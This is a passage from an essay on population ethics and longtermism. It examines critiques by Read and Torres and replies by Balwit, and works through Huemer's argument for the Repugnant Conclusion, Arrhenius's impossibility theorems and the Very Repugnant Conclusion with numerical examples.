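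Read and Torres also move quickly from the claim that more good lives are better to the claim that you *should* add them, which does not follow from the total view alone. They think that adding the 20,000 people would not improve the world at all, even though these people would have lives worth living and would make nobody else worse off. This is much more controversial than saying that we should double everyone's happiness instead. Given that view, the comparison with doubling is unnecessary, and they could have compared adding the people with doing nothing.

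### The party and the long future

The essay ends with another comparison. In one world, 20 billion people live at once, "trash everything, but party hard until the end", and humanity dies out within a lifetime. In the other, only a million people live in each generation, but humanity lasts until 10 billion have existed, which takes 300,000 years if a generation is 30 years. Read and Torres say that longtermists would surely prefer the first world, other things being equal, because it contains twice as many happy people. They think the second is more humane and beautiful, and conclude that longtermists "don't actually care about the future after all".

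They are right that the total view gives no weight to how long humanity lasts. If the average life is equally good in both worlds, the party has the higher total. The long future has a higher total only if its people are on average more than twice as well off. Anyone who thinks it matters in itself that humanity continues, with each generation taking over from the last, will think the total view leaves something out.

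The conclusion about longtermists doesn't follow, though. Read and Torres quote nobody who prefers the party, and a longtermist could value both the number of good lives and the survival of civilisation. The party has the larger total because Read and Torres limit the long future to 10 billion people, far fewer than longtermists hope for. On MacAskill's low estimate of 1,000 future people for each person alive today, about eight trillion people are still to come. A party of 20 billion that ended humanity would prevent more than 99 per cent of those lives, so in practice someone who cared only about the total would have a very strong reason to stop it.

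### Must a longtermist be a utilitarian?

Balwit's main answer to Torres is that longtermism does not depend on any form of utilitarianism, including total utilitarianism. Balwit is a longtermist but not a utilitarian, and says the same of Bostrom. In 2021 Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that our first four priorities should be to reduce existential risk, which covers extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. Balwit complained that Torres had left out the opening words, "for standard utilitarians". Torres included those words when quoting the sentence in the July and November Salon articles.

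Torres answers that they are criticising a view, whatever Bostrom personally believes, and that most of the argument for it comes from total utilitarianism. They quote Joseph Carlsmith telling an effective altruism conference that the simplest argument for focusing on the long-term future is the one available to a "hedonistic total utilitarian". They add that for a contractualist like T. M. Scanlon, people who never come into existence count for nothing, so there is little case for longtermism. By November, Torres had also noted that about 70 per cent or more of effective altruists are utilitarians.

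These are reasonable points about why many people become longtermists, but they don't show that all longtermists have to accept a duty to maximise. The survey figure also doesn't show what MacAskill argues in the book. The contractualist example is less damaging than Torres suggests, because a contractualist can still care about people who *will* exist.

Torres relies on this distinction elsewhere. They say the claim that we shouldn't leave our nuclear waste to whoever is alive 5,000 years from now is "completely different" from the claim that it is very important for 10⁴⁵ digital people to exist. They accuse longtermists of defending the second claim with language that suits the first. Balwit's definition of longtermism is open to this complaint, because someone who feels neutral about creating happy lives can accept its claims that future people have moral worth and that our actions affect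 how well their lives go.

Balwit defends the further claim with an example. Suppose everyone on Earth discovered that they were sterile. People who wanted children would suffer, but Balwit thinks there would be some additional badness in nobody being around to enjoy music, jokes or the beauty of nature. Torres replies, "No, there wouldn't", and asks whether we should cry for the billions of people who could have existed but never will. Our lack of grief for them is a poor guide to whether their absence is bad, since we hardly grieve for most of the strangers who die every day, and their deaths are bad.

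Balwit also defends the total view directly. Torres had used imaginary populations to discredit it in the 2021 essays. Balwit replies that every view in population ethics has very counterintuitive consequences, so one strange implication can't by itself refute a theory. Torres's line-by-line answer stops before this passage, though Torres promises to return to the rest later.

### What MacAskill has said in reply

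MacAskill answered Vinding's criticisms in some detail but has said very little in direct reply to Torres. Torres reports that MacAskill used the phrase "attacking a straw man" in an NPR interview that mentioned Torres's criticisms. Torres took the remark to be about digital people, whom the book mentions only as a possible source of workers and researchers.

Torres had two pieces of evidence that digital people matter more to MacAskill than the book suggests. One was the estimate of 10⁴⁵ in MacAskill's paper with Greaves. The other was an exchange on Reddit, in which a reader asked whether the book covered the wellbeing of digital minds. MacAskill replied that the topic was really important and that he had wanted to discuss it but had run out of space. Torres guessed that he had really left it out because it would sound too strange to the public.

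The exchange shows that MacAskill takes digital minds seriously, but not that he thinks we have a duty to create them. He referred the reader to a paper Bostrom co-wrote about sharing the world with digital minds. The passage Torres quotes is about how to treat such beings once they exist: ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, and respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

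Torres has since put more emphasis on replacement. Jacobin (2025) presented Torres as arguing that many tech leaders, among them Musk and Peter Thiel, expect digital post-humans to replace humanity and see this as progress. This is a separate charge, because we could have a duty to create digital people without replacing anyone, but the container objection applies to it more directly. If equally happy digital people replaced us in equal numbers, the total would not fall. Someone who holds the total view and wants to oppose the replacement has to appeal to something else, such as the wrong of killing existing people.

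## Why the Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid

Anyone who shares Torres's dislike of treating people as containers can reject the total view, but that isn't enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion also follows, by a short argument, from premises that many opponents of the total view accept.

### From A to Z in two moves

Parfit devised the original argument. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, trims it to two moves between three populations. On the scale of Read and Torres's example, they might look like this:

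| | Who exists | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 100 people at 101, plus 19,900 others at 1 | 30,000 | 1.5 |
| Z | The same 20,000 people as in A+, all at 2 | 40,000 | 2 |

Each move has its own premise, and a further premise joins them:

1. Benign addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living is an improvement. So A+ is better than A.
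2. Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two outcomes contain the same number of people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and more equality, it is better. So Z is better than A+.
3. Transitivity: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. So Z is better than A.

The argument has no premise that a higher total is enough to make an outcome better. Non-anti-egalitarianism involves totals, but it applies them only to populations of equal size, which the total and average views always rank the same way.

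Larger numbers give the full Repugnant Conclusion. We can start with 10 billion people at level 100, raise them to 101 and add 3,000 billion people at 0.5. The average is now about 0.83, so putting everyone at level 1 raises the total, the average and equality. Some finite number of extra people will make both moves work, however good the lives in A are and however low we set the positive level in Z.

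MacAskill's version, as the *Book Review* retells it, takes smaller steps. We add five billion people at level 80 to five billion at level 100, then bring everyone to level 95, and so on. If each round doubles the population and lowers the shared level by five points, nineteen rounds lead to about 2.6 million billion people at level 5. The review ends with a trillion people at level 0.01, which is too few to exceed the original population's total wellbeing. Their total would be 10 billion, compared with 500 billion at the start. At that level, it would take more than 50 trillion people.

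### Denying that A+ is better than A

Most opponents of the argument reject benign addition. Huemer defends it on the grounds that the change is bad for no one, since the original 100 people gain and the 19,900 others have lives they are glad to have. Some philosophers would count only people who exist in both outcomes, but those are the original 100, and they are better off in A+.

An opponent therefore has to say that A+ is worse even though it is worse for no one, perhaps because it is so unequal or because excellent lives have become so rare in it. Someone who believes this has no reason to expect that one extra unit for each of the original people will always make up for the inequality or the rarity. Huemer's extra unit is therefore less effective against this opponent than against someone who is merely neutral about adding new people.

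The average view rejects A+ because the average falls from 100 to 1.5. But it can favour creating miserable people over happy ones. If 1,000 people exist at level 100, adding 1,000 more at level 50 lowers the average to 75, while adding ten at −50 lowers it only to about 98.5, so the average view favours adding the ten. The view also makes the value of a new life depend on people we cannot affect. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that the welfare of ancient Egyptians or far-off aliens shouldn't matter when we choose which people to create.

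Critical-level views also reject A+ if the critical level is high enough. But they imply the Sadistic Conclusion, that creating one miserable life can be better than creating many modestly good ones. Defenders could lower the critical level to make such cases milder, but then the lives just above it look barely worth living and the Repugnant Conclusion returns. If they raise it to 30 instead, adding a hundred people at level 20 subtracts 1,000 from the total value, while adding twelve people at −50 subtracts only 960. Lives at level 20 might be quite good, so this version of the Sadistic Conclusion seems worse.

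Neutrality about happy lives could also block the move if it is as "greedy" as Broome thought. According to Thomas, we might then be neutral about adding people even when this benefits everyone who already exists, or neutral between creating good lives and creating bad ones.

A more cautious opponent could borrow Setiya's reply to MacAskill and say that A and A+ are on a par, or cannot be compared. This stops the argument from showing that Z is better than A, but it doesn't let us say that Z is *worse* than A, as most people want to. If Z were worse than A, then A+, which is worse than Z, would also be worse than A. So anyone who says that A+ isn't worse than A has to say that Z isn't either, unless they give up another premise.

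### Denying that Z is better than A+

The move from A+ to Z takes 99 units from each of the original 100 people and gives one unit to each of the other 19,900. Huemer argues that raising the total and the average is presumably good, so Z could be worse only if equality were bad in itself, which almost nobody believes. He overlooks the possibility that Z is worse because no excellent lives remain, which a person can believe without objecting to equality.

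Thomas describes a theory that makes this idea precise. Each life gets two scores, which we can call love and money. We compare populations by their total love and use total money only to break ties. Excellent lives contain at least one unit of love and drab lives contain none, so 100 excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones. Levelling A+ down to Z then makes things worse, because it removes all the love.

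This theory has to deny that we can get from an excellent life to a drab one by a finite series of small steps. The blog post *Utilitarianism wins outright part 8* argues that this denial is not credible, because true love surely isn't infinitely more valuable than slightly less intense love, and we can repeat the comparison until only a brief fling is left. Thomas replies that denying that such a series exists might be surprising but would hardly be repugnant, and that we need a theory of wellbeing to settle this.

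The theory also has odd results when the same people exist in both outcomes. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, imagine one person who enjoys some opera while everyone else has plenty of muzak and potatoes. If opera belongs to the superior class of goods, giving this person one more minute of it would be an improvement even if everyone else then spent their whole lives in severe intestinal pain.

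Risk causes a further problem. Parfit's late view held that each life worth living adds value that doesn't diminish as numbers grow, and that enough excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones. Thomas asks us to choose between the certainty of a world like Z with ten times as many people and a gamble that almost always produces Z but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing A. It is hard to believe that the gamble is better. If it isn't, A is better than Z by at most some limited multiple of the value the extra people add. Enough additional people with drab lives would add more value than that, making the larger population better than A. Parfit could resist by preferring the gamble however small the chance of A, but few people would agree.

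Thomas finds an appeal to vagueness more promising. We cannot say which grain's removal stops a heap from being a heap, and there may likewise be no definite point at which lives become too low in quality for greater numbers to compensate. But Thomas admits that the sample theories built on this idea don't look very promising yet.

### Denying transitivity

A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, accept both steps but deny that "better than" is transitive. They can say that A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is still better than Z.

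Huemer replies that a person with preferences like these would lose money for nothing. Starting with A, they would pay a small fee to swap it for A+, another to swap A+ for Z, and a third to swap Z for A. A person who foresaw this could refuse the first trade, but would then be turning down an outcome they consider better.

Huemer also has an argument that doesn't involve trading. Suppose that p is better than q, q than r, r than s, and s than p, and that the four have no bearing on one another. Having p and r must be better than having q and s, because p is better than q and r is better than s. But having q and s must also be better than having p and r, because q is better than r and s is better than p. Each pair would then be better than the other, which is absurd. Defenders of a circular ranking could deny that we can judge pairs item by item, but it is hard to see why we couldn't when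 the items are unrelated.

### Arrhenius's theorems

One might still hope for some theory that nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius tried to rule this out by proving results about all possible theories of a certain kind. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, shows that any ranking based on wellbeing that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. The conditions, in plain words, are:

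- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- If adding some people who are worse off than the existing population is bad, adding a larger number who are worse off still is at least as bad.
- For some number n, adding n people with very good lives and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.

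The unwelcome conclusions are the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, and the anti-egalitarian conclusion that an unequal population can be better than an equal population of the same size with higher average welfare. The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and the average and critical-level views lead to the Sadistic Conclusion.

Arrhenius later proved further theorems from weaker conditions. Thomas counts six, and objects that four rely on the small steps that the love-and-money theory rules out. Thomas thinks the other two rely on a condition that doesn't capture what egalitarians care about.

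The philosopher Simon Knutsson rejects a more basic assumption, shared by most of the theorems and the condition about n people, that improving good lives can make up for someone else's negative wellbeing. He considers such tradeoffs immoral, so those theorems pose no problem for views like his. But the person in the condition about n people has wellbeing only slightly below zero. To reject that condition, we would have to say that avoiding one life just short of worth living matters more than giving any number of other people wonderful lives instead of drab ones.

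### What the 29 philosophers and economists agreed on

The public statement that MacAskill signed came out of this long search for a way to avoid the conclusion. In it, Zuber and colleagues agreed that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agreed that the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other features matter and might decide whether we should accept it.

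The signatories did not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. They took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. Someone could sign the statement and still believe that the Repugnant Conclusion is strong, but not decisive, evidence against the total view.

The signatories also disagree about why the three points are true. Some think our intuitions about Z are unreliable, and some take the impossibility theorems as arguments *for* the conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the question to have an answer, or think the conclusion makes no difference to real decisions because real populations are limited.

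The statement also quotes Parfit, who late in life called some of his own earlier reasoning a "mistake" because, he said, we can't justifiably reject strong arguments merely by calling their conclusions implausible. His late view still tried to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Do the rival theories have repugnant results too?

Budolfson and Spears, who both signed the statement, think there is no point in trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because every plausible theory implies some version of it. They say philosophers have missed this by comparing A and Z as if nobody else existed, when in practice we always add people to an existing population.

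Suppose that 100,000 people exist at welfare level 0. Adding 100 people at level 100 raises the average to about 0.10, while adding 20,000 people at level 1 raises it to about 0.17. The average view therefore favours adding the drab lives. When the existing people are slightly below zero, the average view can even favour adding many people at exactly zero over adding the excellent lives, which the total view never does.

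The argument shows that the average view doesn't always protect excellent lives. But the result depends on existing people being very badly off. If they were at level 50, the average view would always favour adding the excellent lives. The total view favours adding enough drab lives over the excellent ones whatever the starting point, so it seems to have the problem more often.

The argument works less well against critical-level views. With a critical level of 2, adding people at level 1 makes the outcome worse no matter who else exists, and adding 100 people at level 100 always makes it better. Budolfson and Spears say their proof covers critical-level views, but they explain in a note that this requires renumbering lives so that the critical level becomes zero. "Low positive" lives are then those just above the critical level. Whether it is repugnant to prefer a vast number of them depends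 on how good such lives are, which is the question defenders of a high critical level wanted to raise.

They also suggest that we may really be bothered by any large tradeoff of quality against quantity. Almost every theory has repugnant implications on that definition, but mostly because the definition is so broad. Even if no theory could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, this would only stop us from using it to choose between theories, and we might still think that all of them were wrong about Z.

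### Refusing the conclusion anyway

In *The Problem with Longtermism*, Hyde (2023) objects to MacAskill's remark that the premises are "close to indisputable" (p. 181). Hyde argues that this is no reason to accept the conclusion, because it is what makes the argument a paradox.

Hyde is right that someone who is surer that Z is worse than A than they are of the three premises should infer that one of the premises is false, even if they can't tell which. Huemer accepts that this is sometimes reasonable. For example, we can know that things move even if we can't find the flaw in Zeno's proofs that they don't. But he thinks we should be more willing to give up an intuition when it conflicts with several others and we can explain it as a mistake. He thinks we misjudge Z because we imagine living in it ourselves and forget how many people get to live there, and because we can't really picture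 the difference between a million and a billion.

These are plausible sources of error, but our trouble with large numbers can't be the whole explanation. The example at the start of this section has only 100 people in A and 20,000 in Z. Most of us can picture a town of 20,000, and many of us will still think A is better.

In the *Book Review*, Scott Alexander compares the argument to a mugging. He would rather say that it is neutral or slightly bad to create people whose lives are good but below average, which means rejecting benign addition. If a philosopher proved that this had terrible implications too, Alexander would switch to other axioms or refuse to apply any of them to extreme cases. If offered a series of swaps that each looked like an improvement but ended somewhere awful, he would refuse the first and stay in world A.

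This is a sensible policy for someone facing a series of offers, and it would defeat Huemer's money pump. But it doesn't settle how A+ compares with A when no further offers are coming. Alexander admits that refusing the first swap would feel like giving up an obvious gain.

In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2023) rejects the way the problem is set up. He treats utilitarianism as a political philosophy about how a community should share its resources. Utility is then a device for comparing allocations, not a quantity in people's heads to be added up across imaginary worlds. He thinks a family or country considering having more children should count the children equally if they are born and give them no weight if they aren't. This leads him to the average view. He dismisses the standard counterexamples because they involve situations that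 no real society could face.

Readers replied that utilitarians have usually offered a theory of individual ethics as well, and Quiggin conceded that he probably shouldn't have made claims about the definition. His practical argument also faces a problem that Budolfson and Spears describe in general terms. If we average over everyone who ever lives, and future people will be better off than past people, the average view can favour a larger future population with worse lives over a smaller one with better lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived at level 10. Adding 10 billion at level 50 raises the average to 13.6, but adding 20 billion at level 45 raises it to 15.8. Quiggin wants the smaller population with better lives, so he would have to leave past people out of the average and explain why they don't count.

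### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The Repugnant Conclusion is easier to accept than the Very Repugnant Conclusion because nobody in Z has a bad life. The Very Repugnant Conclusion, which involves hellish lives, is the objection MacAskill considers strongest, according to Vinding.

The total view clearly implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of 1,000 billion. If we replace them with ten billion people at −100, the total falls to minus 1,000 billion, but adding a little over 2,000 billion people at level 1 raises it above the original total. A critical level of 2 makes almost no difference, because adding enough people at level 3 then has the same effect.

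Arrhenius's later chapter *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) points out that we could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one by giving more weight to suffering. MacAskill agrees that suffering deserves extra weight. But counting each unit of suffering twice only raises the number of people needed at level 1 from 2,000 billion to 3,000 billion. With any fixed weight, a large enough population would still outweigh the suffering. To avoid the conclusion this way, we would have to say that no number of slightly good lives can make up for enough terrible ones.

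MacAskill argues that we shouldn't let some suffering outweigh *any* amount of happiness, and his argument relies on the same difficulty with small probabilities that Thomas raises for Parfit. He could take a middle position, that blissful lives can make up for hellish ones but lives barely worth living cannot. He would then have to treat good lives as different in kind from barely good ones, and he could use that difference to reject the original Repugnant Conclusion too.
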